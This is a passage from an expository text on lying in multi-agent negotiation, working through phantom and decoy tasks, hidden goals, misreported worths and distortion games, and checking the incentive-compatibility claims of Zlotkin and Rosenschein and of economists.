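Agent 1 now claims to have another letter, for an address c three steps beyond b. This raises its declared stand-alone cost to 12. Agent 2 won't go to c, because that trip takes 8 steps and its own round takes only 6. Agent 1 must therefore take c, and b is on the way. In the only deal with a positive product, agent 1 goes to b and c, and agent 2 goes to a. Agent 1 actually walks only to b and back, so its true saving rises from 3 to 4. Agent 2's saving falls to 2. Agent 2 never handles the letter for c,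 so the lie goes undetected.

Claiming extra work helps agent 1 here because it replaces the coin toss with the outcome agent 1 wanted. Hiding a letter can do the same. If agent 1 leaves b off its list, its declared cost is 4. A trip to a would then appear to save it nothing, so the rule sends it to b, and its true saving is again 4.

The gain from hiding a letter can be larger on a map with a loop. In the 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a ring of eight points, one of them the post office. Agent 1 has one letter for a point next to the post office and another for the point three steps from the post office in the other direction. Agent 2 has a letter for the point directly opposite the post office. Each would walk 8 steps alone, and one trip round the ring delivers everything, so they toss a coin for the trip and each expects to save 4 steps. If agent 1 hides the nearby letter, it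 appears to need only 6 steps alone, so it can refuse any 8-step trip round the ring. Agent 2 then has to deliver both declared letters and saves nothing, while agent 1 delivers the hidden letter in 2 steps and saves 6.

These lies work because there are so few pure deals that agent 1 can rule out one or two and leave only the deal it likes. Lotteries make that harder, since the agents can adjust the odds.

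### How lotteries expose phantoms

Suppose the postmen in the phantom case must use an all-or-nothing deal. The declared stand-alone costs are 12 and 6, and one full round costs 12, so agent 1 is assigned the round with probability 3/4. It would walk only 6 steps if assigned the round, so its expected cost is 4.5. Its saving is therefore 1.5, half of what it would have saved by declaring honestly. Because the rule counts the claimed extra work as real, it gives agent 1 a larger share of the work.

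With probability 1/4, agent 2 draws the round instead and asks for the letter to c. This risk is unavoidable. If T* and c₁* are the total cost and agent 1's stand-alone cost according to its false list, agent 2 draws everything with probability

(T* − c₁* + c₂)/(2T*)

The combined list costs at least as much as agent 1's own, so this probability is positive whenever agent 2 has any work of its own. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 paper makes the penalty for a discovered lie infinite, so that even a tiny chance of discovery deters phantoms. The paper also assumes that lies can be discovered only during the negotiation, so under a pure deal agent 2 never learns whether agent 1 walked to c.

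### A decoy that needs little information

A decoy avoids this risk, because the agent can produce the letter. On the map with three routes, agent 1 has letters for the square and the three addresses on the long route, and agent 2 has letters for the two addresses on the middle route. Their stand-alone costs are 6 and 4, and the full round costs 7. The surplus is 3, so each agent saves 1.5, and agent 1 draws the full round with probability 9/14.

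Agent 1 now invents a letter for the short route. It would pass that address anyway on its own round, so its declared cost is still 6. The full round, however, rises to 9. The declared surplus falls to 1, and each agent's declared saving is 0.5. Agent 1 draws the full round with probability 11/18, but it skips the fake letter and walks only 7 steps:

true saving of agent 1 = 6 − (11/18 × 7) ≈ 1.72

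Agent 2 saves only 0.5, because it walks all 9 steps whenever it draws the round. The total saving falls from 3 to about 2.22, because agent 2 sometimes makes a detour to deliver a worthless letter.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent can use this trick without knowing the other's list. Under an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 draws everything with probability

p = ½ + (c₁ − c₂)/(2T)

A decoy on agent 1's own route doesn't change c₁ but may raise T. If agent 1 has the higher stand-alone cost, a higher T moves p down towards ½, so agent 1 does less of the real work. If T doesn't rise, the division stays the same. Agent 1 therefore only needs to know that its stand-alone cost is the higher one. If it were the lower one, a higher T would move p up towards ½, and agent 1 would do more of the real work.

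There is a limit to the gain. Subadditivity prevents the declared total from exceeding c₁ + c₂, so p can't fall below c₁/(c₁ + c₂). Agent 1's true saving is then at most

c₁S/(c₁ + c₂)

In the example this is 1.8. Decoys of this kind can raise agent 1's share of the surplus from 50% to at most its share of the stand-alone costs, which is 60% here.

If agent 1 couldn't produce the letter, the same claim would be a phantom, and a modest fine would deter it. The lie gains about 0.22 steps, and agent 2 asks for the letter with probability 7/18, so the fine has to be worth more than about 0.57 steps. Somebody would have to collect it, though, and the model otherwise has no payments. An honest agent might also be fined if its customer cancelled a letter at the last moment.

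When costs are concave, agent 1 can't gain by declaring a decoy, even under general mixed deals. Concavity means that a decoy adds at least as much to the cost of agent 1's own list as to the cost of the combined list. The declared surplus therefore can't fall, and neither can agent 2's half of it. Agent 2's saving is real, because the calculation already includes any decoys it has to deliver. Since a decoy doesn't increase the agents' total real saving and agent 2's part of that saving doesn't shrink, agent 1 can't gain.

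### A hidden letter under mixed deals

The choice between mixed and all-or-nothing deals can matter a great deal when an agent hides tasks. Suppose six addresses, a to f, are each one step from the post office on a star-shaped map. Agent 1 has letters for every address except b, and agent 2 for every address except f. Each would need 10 steps alone. Together they need 12, so the surplus is 8 steps and honest agents save 4 each.

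Suppose agent 1 hides its letter to a. Its declared cost falls to 8, but the total stays at 12 because agent 2 also has a letter for a. The declared surplus is now 6, so each agent's declared saving is 3.

Agent 1's true saving depends on who goes to a. If agent 1 does, it delivers the hidden letter on the same trip. If agent 2 does, agent 1 has to make a separate trip of 2 steps, because agent 2 can't deliver a letter it has never seen. If r is the probability of that separate trip, then

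true saving of agent 1 = 3 + 2 − 2r = 5 − 2r

The 3 is the declared saving, and the first 2 is the part of agent 1's stand-alone cost that it concealed. Agent 1 gains from the lie if r is less than ½.

| Bundles in the lottery | Agent 1's odds | r | Agent 1's true saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, f / b, c, d, e | 3/4 for a, f | 1/4 | 4½ |
| Everything / nothing | 5/12 for everything | 7/12 | 3⅚ |
| b, f / a, c, d, e | 3/4 for b, f | 3/4 | 3½ |

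Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the first two deals and conclude that hiding can be beneficial under mixed deals, even if the mechanism sometimes picks the all-or-nothing one. But the rule could also select the deal in the last row, which has the same declared utilities, and 22 divisions of the letters satisfy the rule. The declared lists give all six addresses the same cost, so if the mechanism picks among the 22 with equal probability, each letter goes to agent 1 with probability 5/12. The average true saving is then 3⅚, less than honesty would give. Hiding is therefore beneficial on average in this example only if the mechanism favours deals like the one in the first row.

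The smaller map with addresses a and b supports their conclusion better. If agent 1 hides its letter to b there, only two mixed deals fit the declared figures. One sends agent 1 to b for certain, which gives it a true saving of 4. The other is an all-or-nothing lottery, which gives it a true saving of 2⅔. If the deal is chosen at random, agent 1 saves 3⅓ on average, compared with 3 if it is honest.

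### Do all-or-nothing deals stop agents from hiding tasks?

False claims can benefit an agent in both the star and ring examples. On the ring, hiding the nearby letter gives agent 1 a saving of 6 under pure deals but only 3¾ under an all-or-nothing deal, less than the 4 it gets by being honest.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's general argument is that whenever agent 1 escapes the full load, it still has to do the hidden tasks alone. Let ℓ be the cost of doing only those tasks, and let p* be agent 1's chance of drawing the full load after the lie. Its expected work is

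p*T + (1 − p*)ℓ = ½[T + ℓ + (c₁* − c₂)(T − ℓ)/T*]

With an honest list, agent 1's work would have been ½[T + c₁ − c₂]. Subadditivity implies that T* ≥ T − ℓ and c₁* + ℓ ≥ c₁. If agent 1's declared list costs no more than agent 2's, the last term in the first expression is at least c₁* − c₂. The bracket is then at least T + ℓ + c₁* − c₂, which is at least T + c₁ − c₂, so hiding can't reduce agent 1's work.

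Zlotkin and Rosenschein state their theorem without a condition on whose list costs more, but it needs one to hold. Suppose the tasks are faxes, for which costs are modular, and every connection costs 1. Agent 1 has faxes for five cities, and agent 2 has faxes for two of those five. With honest lists, c₁ is 5, c₂ is 2 and T is 5, so each agent saves 1.

Now agent 1 hides its fax to one of the two shared cities. The declared costs are 4 and 2, T* is still 5, and each agent's declared saving is ½. Agent 1 therefore draws the full load with probability 0.7. In that case it has to connect to the shared city for agent 2 anyway, and it sends its own fax at the same time. With probability 0.3, it makes only the hidden connection. Its expected cost is

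0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8

So agent 1 saves 1.2 instead of 1, and agent 2 saves only ½. The agents waste 0.3 on average because they sometimes connect to the same city twice.

The last step of the published proof is wrong. It replaces one factor with a smaller one in a term that also contains c₂ − c₁, which is valid only if c₂ is at least as large as c₁. The same example also contradicts the broader theorem that no lie benefits the liar in a concave domain with all-or-nothing deals, since the fax domain is concave as well as modular.

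All-or-nothing deals are still a useful safeguard. They make phantoms risky in any subadditive domain, remove the gain from decoys in concave ones, and keep an agent from gaining by hiding tasks if its list takes no more work than the other's. They are weakest against the agent with more to do, which is likely to end up doing all the tasks and so seldom has to do a hidden one separately. That agent is also the one that can use a decoy without knowing the other's list.

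Yagodnick and Rosenschein, in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, extend the theorem on hiding to groups of any size, so the fax example is an exception to their version too. With modular costs and n agents, hiding a task that is also on someone else's list changes the liar's utility by

ℓ(p* − 1/n)

as long as a lottery can still equalise the declared utilities. Hiding therefore pays for any agent with better than average odds of drawing the full load.

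Yagodnick and Rosenschein also find that an equal split can give members of a larger group a reason to leave. In their example, two postmen both have letters for the same two addresses, a round of 8 steps, and a third has a letter for somewhere else, a round of 6. The whole surplus of 8 steps comes from the overlap between the first two. The product rule gives each postman 2⅔ steps, but the first two could save 4 each by leaving the third out.

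### Goals that come true by accident

In a state-oriented domain, an agent that conceals part of its goal may not have to achieve that part itself, because another agent may do it without knowing. For example, if two agents are arranging the same blocks, one may put a block where the other secretly wants it. This doesn't happen with hidden letters, since a postman can visit an address without delivering the letters that another postman has hidden.

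Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, showed that an agent can gain by lying in some encounters in a version of the blocks world. They also analysed how the scope for lying depends on whether an encounter is cooperative, a compromise or a conflict. Their later article on state-oriented domains contains a clear example. Agent 1 wants the black block on a grey block in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the white block on a grey block in slot 1. Both grey blocks must be on the table. Either agent alone would need 8 operations. Together they also need 8, split into roles of 2 and 6 operations as in the earlier problem with grey bases. Honest agents toss a fair coin for the roles, so each expects to do 4 operations and has an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4.

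Agent 1 can instead claim that it would be happy with the black block on any block in slot 2. It could achieve that alone with 2 operations, so its declared baseline is 2. It can then refuse any deal that doesn't guarantee it the light role, which forces agent 2 to take the heavy one. The only arrangement that satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's pretended goal happens to be the one agent 1 really wants. Agent 1 therefore achieves its true goal with 2 operations, for a true utility of 6, while agent 2's utility falls from 4 to 2.

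Agent 1 could also declare a different goal, such as having slot 3 empty and nothing on top of the black block. It would need 4 operations to reach that goal alone, and the agents would again give it the light role. The declared baseline is 4 too low, and agent 1's work falls by half of that, from 4 to 2, as it would with a falsely declared baseline. The more extreme lie gains agent 1 nothing more, because the lightest role still takes 2 operations.

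For such a lie to work, the pretended goal must take less work to achieve than the real one, and the agreed plan must still end in a state that satisfies the real one. Agent 1 therefore needs a good idea of what agent 2 wants. If it guesses wrong, the blocks may end up in an arrangement that satisfies only the pretended goal. Suppose achieving the real goal is worth 8 to agent 1, and it can't repair the result afterwards. If the plan achieves the real goal with probability π, lying gives agent 1 an average of 8π − 2, which is more than the 4 it gets by telling the truth only if π is greater than 3/4.

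An all-or-nothing deal doesn't help here, because it protects against lying by making the liar do the hidden work alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that both lies work with every type of deal they consider. They could not construct an incentive-compatible mechanism for state-oriented domains in which agents' goals are private.

### The interference decoy

A lie about goals can pay even when the agents have no goal in common. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, the agents again want different stacks of blocks reversed, and toss a coin for the stack that they will reverse together at a cost of 2 each. This time each goal is worth only 8. With honest declarations the coin is fair, and each agent's expected utility is

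½(8 − 2) − ½(2) = 2

Agent 1 then claims that it would also accept another outcome, the white block alone in slot 2, which it could achieve by itself with 6 units of work. This lowers its declared baseline from 8 to 6. The invented alternative would interfere with agent 2's goal, and the two agents do less work by carrying out agent 1's real goal together than by accommodating the alternative. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the lie an interference decoy. Unlike a decoy letter, which adds to the work that agent 1 says it has, this lie adds an easier way to satisfy agent 1.

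Let q be the probability that the agents pursue agent 1's goal. The declared utilities are

agent 1: q(6 − 2) − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2

agent 2: (1 − q)(8 − 2) − 2q = 6 − 8q

These are the same declared utilities as in the earlier case with work before the toss. Zlotkin and Rosenschein again give the odds as 4/7, which would make agent 1's true utility 2 4/7. Those odds equalise the declared utilities but don't maximise their product, which is

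(6q − 2)(6 − 8q) = −48q² + 52q − 12

Its derivative, 52 − 96q, is zero at q = 13/24, as before. Agent 1 really values its goal at 8, so its true utility is

8 × 13/24 − 2 = 2⅓

The lie still pays under the product rule, but agent 1 gains only ⅓ over honesty, not the 4/7 implied by the printed odds.

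## What happens when both sides misreport?

If both agents understate their worths by the same amount, the lies cancel out, just as equal honest mistakes do. But in the blocks example, where the roles cost 2 and 6 and the true worths are 3 and 6, the deal fails if the understatements total more than the surplus of 1.

Against an honest opponent, agent 1 can take the whole surplus by declaring 2, and agent 2 can take it by declaring 5. If both try this, they reach no deal. The table gives their true utilities, with agent 1's first.

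| | Agent 2 declares 6 (true) | Agent 2 declares 5.5 | Agent 2 declares 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 declares 3 (true) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 |
| Agent 1 declares 2.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | no deal |
| Agent 1 declares 2 | 1 and 0 | no deal | no deal |

Honesty is not an equilibrium here, since either agent would gain by declaring less. The equilibria in which the agents reach a deal are the pairs of declarations that add up to exactly 8. The reported surplus is then zero, and each agent does as much work as it declared. Neither gains by changing its declaration, because declaring less loses the deal and declaring more means doing more work. Agent 1's declaration can be anywhere between 2 and 3, so every division of the surplus is an equilibrium. The product rule therefore no longer singles out one division, which was the designers' reason for adopting it.

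There are also equilibria without a deal. Suppose agent 1 declares 1 and agent 2 declares 4. To get a deal, agent 1 would have to declare 4, which is more than the goal is worth to it. Agent 2 can't get a deal whatever it declares, because agent 1 has declared less than the cost of the light role.

Rasmusen offers a reason to expect an equal split when both sides choose how tough to be and toughness makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough. For example, suppose the agents choose toughness t₁ and t₂, agent i's share of the surplus is tᵢ/(t₁ + t₂), and the talks fail with probability t₁ + t₂. In equilibrium both choose ¼, so they split the surplus equally when they reach a deal, but the talks fail half the time.

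### When neither agent knows the other's worth

The equilibria in which the declarations add up to exactly 8 require each agent to know what the other will declare. Suppose instead that agent 1's worth is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4, agent 2's is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 6, and each agent knows only its own worth.

An agent that raises its declaration slightly makes a few more deals, but it does more work in all the deals it would have made anyway. Suppose agent 2's declarations are spread evenly up to a maximum of 5.5. If agent 1 declares d₁, it gets a deal whenever agent 2 declares at least 8 − d₁, which is a range of length d₁ − 2.5. Raising d₁ by a small amount extends this range by the same amount. Each extra deal is worth w₁ − d₁ to agent 1, and each existing deal costs it half the increase. The gain and the loss balance when

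w₁ − d₁ = (d₁ − 2.5)/2

The same calculation for agent 2 leads to an equilibrium in which the agents declare

agent 1: w₁ − (w₁ − 2.5)/3

agent 2: w₂ − (w₂ − 4.5)/3

These formulas apply to worths above 2.5 and 4.5. Agents with lower worths never get a deal.

The declarations add up to at least 8 only if the true worths add up to at least 8.5. The agents therefore miss every deal with a surplus below ½, which is 7/16 of the deals that honest agents would make. The missed deals are the least valuable, so the agents lose only about 16% of the total surplus.

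With true worths of 3 and 6, agent 1 declares about 2.83 and agent 2 declares 5.5. They still reach a deal, but their utilities are ⅓ and ⅔ instead of ½ each. Agent 2 can understate its worth by more without much risk because its worth is at the top of its range. The misreports cancel out only if both agents have equally strong incentives to misreport.

Bargaining doesn't always waste surplus when values are private. In *Bargaining among partners*, Loertscher and Marx (2024) find that two agents whose possible values overlap can bargain efficiently only if they have equal bargaining power. People may be less calculating than these agents, though. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes a persistent tendency to shade bids even when honesty is strictly the best strategy.

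### Strict and tolerant mechanisms

Zlotkin and Rosenschein study agents that, like the two drivers at the intersection, know each other's goals and stand-alone costs but not each other's worths. They describe the temptation to understate one's worth as a free-rider problem, in which each agent wants the other to do more of the work.

Their two mechanisms compare each declared worth with the agent's stand-alone cost, which both sides know:

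- If both declarations are at least as high as the stand-alone costs, the agents bargain under the product rule with the declared worths as baselines.
- If only one agent's declaration is high enough, that agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or pursue its own goal alone.
- If neither declaration is high enough, the strict mechanism ends the talks and nobody does anything. The tolerant mechanism lets the agents bargain anyway.

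An agent that declares too little therefore risks handing control of the talks to the other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose that, unless both agents would have to do more than their stand-alone costs, each should use the Min-Sufficient Strategy and declare

min(wᵢ, max(cᵢ, M))

This is the agent's stand-alone cost, or the cost of the lightest role if that is higher, but never more than its true worth.

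In the school run, the parents' stand-alone costs are 3 and 4, and the shared plan takes 6 units of driving. Suppose their worths are 5 and 7. If they declared these honestly, they would drive 2 and 4 units. Under the Min-Sufficient Strategy, they declare 3 and 4, and drive 2.5 and 3.5 units. The first parent has no reason to declare less than 3, because the neighbour could then offer her a deal in which she drives almost 3 units, and she could do no better by driving alone.

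When both agents must do more than their stand-alone costs, Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose the Min-Concession Strategy:

min(wᵢ, cᵢ + (T − c₁ − c₂)/2)

T − c₁ − c₂ is the extra work the agents have to do because of each other, and each offers to do half of it. In the blocks example, both stand-alone costs are 2 and T is 8, so each agent offers to do 2 extra units and declares a worth of 4. If the true worths are 10 and 13, the agents do 4 units each. Honest agents would have done 2.5 and 5.5, so in this case mutual misreporting makes the division equal.

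The two strategies lead to the same division whenever the worths are high enough and the roles allow it:

expected work of agent 1 = (T + c₁ − c₂)/2

Under Min-Sufficient, the usual formula gives each agent's share of the work, with the stand-alone costs as baselines. Under Min-Concession, the declarations add up to T, so each agent does what it declared, which is the same share.

The tidy agents mentioned earlier also divide the work this way. Each offers to do enough of the work to leave the other with no more than the other's stand-alone cost, so agent 1's baseline is T − c₂ and agent 2's is T − c₁. The baselines again differ by c₁ − c₂, and in the blocks example both are 6. So private worths affect whether the agents reach a deal, but not how they divide the work.

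### Where the mechanisms fail

Zlotkin and Rosenschein check nine cases. In the table, "stable" means that neither agent gains by changing its declaration. An agent can afford its goal alone if the goal is worth at least the agent's stand-alone cost.

| Case | Result | Strict | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both agents gain from each other's presence** | | | |
| Both can afford their goals alone | Deal | Stable, efficient | Stable, efficient |
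| Only one can | Deal | Stable, efficient | Stable, efficient |
| Neither can | Deal only under tolerant rules | Stable | Efficient |
| **One gains and the other must compromise** | | | |
| The compromiser's worth covers the lightest role | Deal | Stable, efficient | Stable, efficient |
| It doesn't | No deal | Stable | Stable |
| The other agent can't afford its goal alone | Compromiser acts alone | Stable, efficient | Stable, efficient |
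| **Both must compromise** | | | |
| Both worths cover equal concessions | Deal | Stable, efficient | Stable, efficient |
| They don't, but a deal is possible | No deal | Neither | Neither |
| One agent can't afford its goal alone | The other acts alone | Stable, efficient | Stable, efficient |

The mechanisms differ only in the third case. Suppose the school run is worth 2.8 to one parent and 3.6 to the neighbour. Neither would drive alone, but the shared plan is worth 0.4 more than it costs. Under the strict mechanism, honest parents lose this surplus. Under the tolerant mechanism, they drive 2.6 and 3.4 units. But the neighbour could drive only 3.2 units by declaring 3.2 instead of 3.6, so honesty isn't stable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein reply that agents don't know which case they are in and may therefore be unlikely to deviate. The earlier calculation with uncertain worths suggests that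 uncertainty will make them more cautious but not honest.

The strict mechanism is stable in this case only because Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that no rational agent declares more than its true worth. But an agent can gain by overstating here. If the first parent declares 3 instead of 2.8, she gains the right to make an offer and can propose that the neighbour drive 3.5 units and she drive 2.5, which benefits both. If the neighbour refuses and she has to drive alone, she loses only 0.2.

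The second case also depends on what the agent with control offers. Suppose the worths are 5 and 3.5, so driving alone is worthwhile only for the first parent. If she believes the neighbour's declaration of 3.5 and offers a deal in which the neighbour drives exactly that much, the neighbour gains nothing by being honest. By declaring 3.1, the neighbour could drive only 3.1 units, and the first parent would still prefer driving the other 2.9 to driving 3 alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein don't specify the offer, so their claim of stability needs a further assumption about it.

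In the fifth case both agents do nothing, which is inefficient because at least one would gain by pursuing its goal alone. Suppose the roles cost 3 and 5, the stand-alone costs are 7 and 2, and agent 2's worth is 2.5. Agent 2 can't accept even the lighter role, but its declaration is still above its stand-alone cost, so agent 1 doesn't gain the right to act alone.

### Agents that can't compromise equally

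The eighth case, which includes the original blocks example, is the only one in which neither mechanism is stable or efficient. With worths of 3 and 6, equal concessions would have each agent declare 4. Agent 1 can't declare more than 3, so it declares 3, while agent 2 declares 4. The declarations total 7, but the plan requires 8, so the deal fails. Agent 2 would have done better to declare 5 and get the deal.

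If both agents follow the tidy strategy instead, each is willing to declare a worth of up to 6. Agent 1 still declares its true worth of 3 and agent 2 declares 6, so they reach a deal. But agent 2 could save half a unit of work by declaring 5.

Public information can't solve this problem, because agent 2 knows the stand-alone costs and the cost of the plan but not whether agent 1 is really unable to do 4 units of work. If agent 2 always made up the shortfall, an agent with a worth of 10 could declare 3 and do less work. If it never did, agents whose worths really were 3 would lose deals that could have benefited both sides.

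Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that Min-Concession would be both stable and efficient here if the agents could also use the coin-toss deals designed for conflicts. In the blocks example, the agents could toss a fair coin and let the winner pursue its goal alone at a cost of 2. Their expected utilities would be ½(3 − 2) = ½ and ½(6 − 2) = 2. Agent 1 would do as well as under the honest joint plan, and agent 2 would do better by 1½. As in any pure conflict, modest lies about worth wouldn't change the odds. So the conjecture is plausible for this example, but the agents would reach only one of their two goals.

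Zlotkin and Rosenschein contradict themselves about whether they have found an incentive-compatible mechanism for private worths. They claim to have found one when they introduce incomplete information and again in their conclusion, but after analysing the nine cases they write, "The above mechanism is not incentive compatible." Their analysis supports the quoted statement. In the first case, honesty isn't the best strategy, because each agent has a reason to declare its stand-alone cost even if its true worth is much higher. The mechanism still often leads to an efficient deal in equilibrium.

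### Declaring a whole utility function

Economists have studied a more general version, the distortion game, in which each agent declares an entire utility function and the bargaining rule treats the declarations as true. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied the single-good case described earlier, in which agents may declare only concave functions. Each agent then declares a straight line, the least concave function allowed, and they share the good equally.

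In the earlier example with 12 hours of savings, an honest agent with a square-root utility gets 4 hours against an agent with a linear utility. If the first agent also declares a linear utility, each gets 6 hours. The second agent can't regain the lost 2 hours by changing its report, because it already declares the least concave function allowed.

This game ends better than the game of declared worths because the agents have less to lie about. The disagreement outcome is fixed at zero and changes of scale have no effect, so only the curvature of the reported utility function matters. Requiring the function to be concave limits how far an agent can misreport that curvature. In the game of declared worths, only the risk of losing the deal limits how far an agent understates its worth.

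The result changes if agents can also pretend to like risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why an agent willing to lie would declare only concave utility functions. He scales each agent's utility so that getting nothing counts as 0 and getting everything as 1. If the declared functions would make the boundary of the set of possible utilities bend inward, a fair coin decides who gets everything.

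Nash's rule gives each agent at least half of the utility it declares for getting everything. An agent can exploit this guarantee by declaring a utility function that reaches ½ only at a large share. The other agent must then accept a smaller share or the coin toss, whose true expected utility is ½ for each agent. Gómez proves that an efficient division can result from an equilibrium exactly when both agents like it at least as much as the coin toss.

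In the 12-hour example, the agent with linear utility needs at least 6 hours to accept the division over a coin toss. The risk-averse agent, who has square-root utility, needs only 3, because √(3/12) = ½. The risk-averse agent can therefore end up with anything from 3 to 6 hours.

| Declarations | Risk-averse agent | Risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Any concave function allowed | 6 hours | 6 hours |
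| Any increasing function allowed | 3 to 6 hours | 6 to 9 hours |

Restricting the agents to concave functions gives the risk-averse agent its best result in this range. Gómez explains that this agent benefits because it has more room to misreport. Without the restriction, the agents no longer have a dominant strategy, so the order of moves matters. An agent that can credibly commit to its declaration first can choose the end of the range it prefers. If both claim too much, they toss a coin for everything, which is worse for a risk-averse agent than many of the divisions they could have agreed on.

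### Several goods, or several jobs

When the agents divide more than one good, they may also be able to lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, connects the equilibria of this distortion game to market prices. Suppose each agent starts with half of every good and can trade at fixed prices. In an equal-income competitive allocation, each agent has its favourite bundle among those it can afford, and the two bundles together use up the available goods. Sobel adds the constraint that no agent can plan to buy more of a good than exists. He proves that, for a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, every such allocation under the agents' true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of the game.

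The theorem is about dividing goods, but it also applies to some kinds of work. Suppose two firms each need jobs A and B done, and each would do both alone if the talks failed. When one firm does part of a job, it saves the other from doing that part. The firms are therefore dividing two goods, relief from A and relief from B.

Suppose agent 1 needs three hours for task A and one for task B, while agent 2 needs one hour for each. If both are honest, the product rule assigns A to agent 2 and B to agent 1. But in equilibrium, agent 2 may falsely report that A is especially burdensome for it too. The table shows three equilibria in which both agents report the same relative burdens.

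| Declared burden of A compared with B | Agent 1 does | Agent 2 does | Hours saved by agents 1 and 2 | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All of B | All of A | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| Twice as large | All of B, 1/4 of A | 3/4 of A | 2.25 and 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Three times as large | All of B, 1/3 of A | 2/3 of A | 2 and 1.33 | 2.67 |

The middle row is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its declaration. If relief from A counts as 2 and relief from B as 1, the total is 3. Nash's rule guarantees each agent at least half of its declared total, so neither can get more than 1.5 on this scale. With 1.5, Agent 1 does best by avoiding three-quarters of A, and Agent 2 does best by avoiding all of B and a quarter of A. Both can do so at once.

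In each of these equilibria, no change would benefit both agents, and both do at least as well as if each did half of each job. The total time rises because agent 2 lies to pass some of its work to the slower agent. Efficiency in the economists' sense doesn't prevent this, as the labelling example showed for honest agents.

The equilibria also depend on how ties are broken. When both agents declare the same relative burdens, many divisions are equally good according to the declarations, so Sobel also lets the agents declare how to break ties. In the middle row, a machine might break the tie by giving each agent half of each job. The agents would then save 2 hours and 1 hour, respectively, and work 3 hours in total, so both would do worse.

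### Private rankings and other rules

Kıbrıs explains that when the agents' rankings of the possible bundles are also private, there is no longer a dominant strategy, and each agent's best declaration depends on the other's.

He extends the connection with market prices to agents that start with different amounts of each good and keep them if the talks fail. When two such agents declare linear utilities in equilibrium, the outcome is a constrained competitive allocation for their true utilities, and every such allocation can arise this way. The result holds for any bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves no agent worse off than if the talks fail, so Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's give the same set of these outcomes.

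The proof relies on a limit to what one agent can take from the others. If all the others declare linear utilities with the same prices, none of them will accept a bundle worth less at those prices than their starting goods. The remaining agent therefore can't get a bundle worth more than its own starting goods, so it can do no better than its favourite among the bundles it could have bought.

For more than two agents, Kıbrıs needs an assumption he calls interiority, meaning that an agent prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. He suggests that a planner could get competitive outcomes by restricting agents to linear declarations, or by publishing the result so that agents know to make linear declarations. This matters because the game has other equilibria, and Gómez notes that Sobel found some with non-linear declarations in an example that wasn't especially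 contrived.

Later work reaches similar conclusions for other rules. Lahiri (1989), in *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities*, shows that equal-income competitive allocations are also equilibrium outcomes under coalitionally fair rules. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves the same for any number of agents under a rule that scales their utilities and maximises the sum. He also gives conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes when agents do not randomise their declarations.

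*Let them cheat!* (2012) shows that when agents can misreport under a rule that equalises their sacrifices, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the constrained competitive allocations from equal division. The proof assumes that all goods are normal, meaning that agents want more of each good when their income rises. Without that assumption, misreporting can lead to other outcomes.

*Self-optimality and efficiency in utility distortion games* (1992) examines when honesty is an equilibrium. It calls a set of preferences self-optimal if agents who have them would have no reason to misreport them. In the blocks example, worths of 3 and 5 are self-optimal because they leave no surplus to bargain over, but worths of 3 and 6 are not. Replacing the bargaining rule wouldn't remove every incentive to lie. *The Walrasian rule is OM* notes that when preferences are linear, no efficient and reasonably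 fair rule for dividing goods always makes honesty the best strategy.

### A joint plan as a public good

The comparison with dividing goods works less well when failed talks leave the work undone. A joint plan is then more like a public good, such as a bridge, which both agents can use once somebody has paid for it. Kıbrıs also analyses bargaining over public goods. His agents bargain over how much to produce and how to share the cost, and each can misreport how much it values the good.

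The counterpart of a competitive allocation is a Lindahl allocation. Each agent pays its own price per unit of the public good, the prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at those prices all the agents want the same amount. Kıbrıs proves that every Lindahl allocation for the true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game. Under his interiority assumption, every equilibrium in which the agents declare linear utilities also produces a Lindahl allocation for the true utilities.

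Without interiority, the agents can get stuck at an outcome where neither can gain by changing its declaration alone. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the prices two agents say they would pay add up to less than the cost, so they produce nothing, although both would benefit from some production. This is like the blocks example with declarations of 1 and 4, where the plan costs 8 and neither agent can rescue it.

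Interiority rules out equilibria without a deal because an agent would rather pay the rest of the price for a small amount of the public good than have none. That makes sense for a good such as street lighting, which a town can buy one lamp at a time. A joint plan in a state-oriented domain usually achieves a goal completely or not at all, so an agent can't get just a small part of it. Equilibria without a deal therefore remain possible, and the encouraging results about dividing goods don't remove this main risk of mutual understatement.

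The economists' results also don't cover some of the lies that are possible in task-oriented domains. When two postmen have the same known cost function, they have no private utility function to distort, but they can still lie about which letters they have. The closest equivalent in the exchange model is lying about what one owns at the start. Kıbrıs assumes that everyone can observe this and leaves lies about it to future work.

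## Can a rule make honest reports worthwhile?

If a rule divides work using only the agents' declarations, an agent that knows the other's utilities can usually exploit it. Stuart Armstrong gives a short proof in *Lying in negotiations*. Suppose agent 1 is honest and agent 2 knows agent 1's utilities. Armstrong calls an outcome admissible if agent 2 can get the rule to choose it by declaring some utility function. Agent 2 can pick its favourite admissible outcome and declare a utility function that leads to it. Fixing the disagreement outcome, so that agent 2 can't misstate it, only shrinks the set of admissible outcomes.

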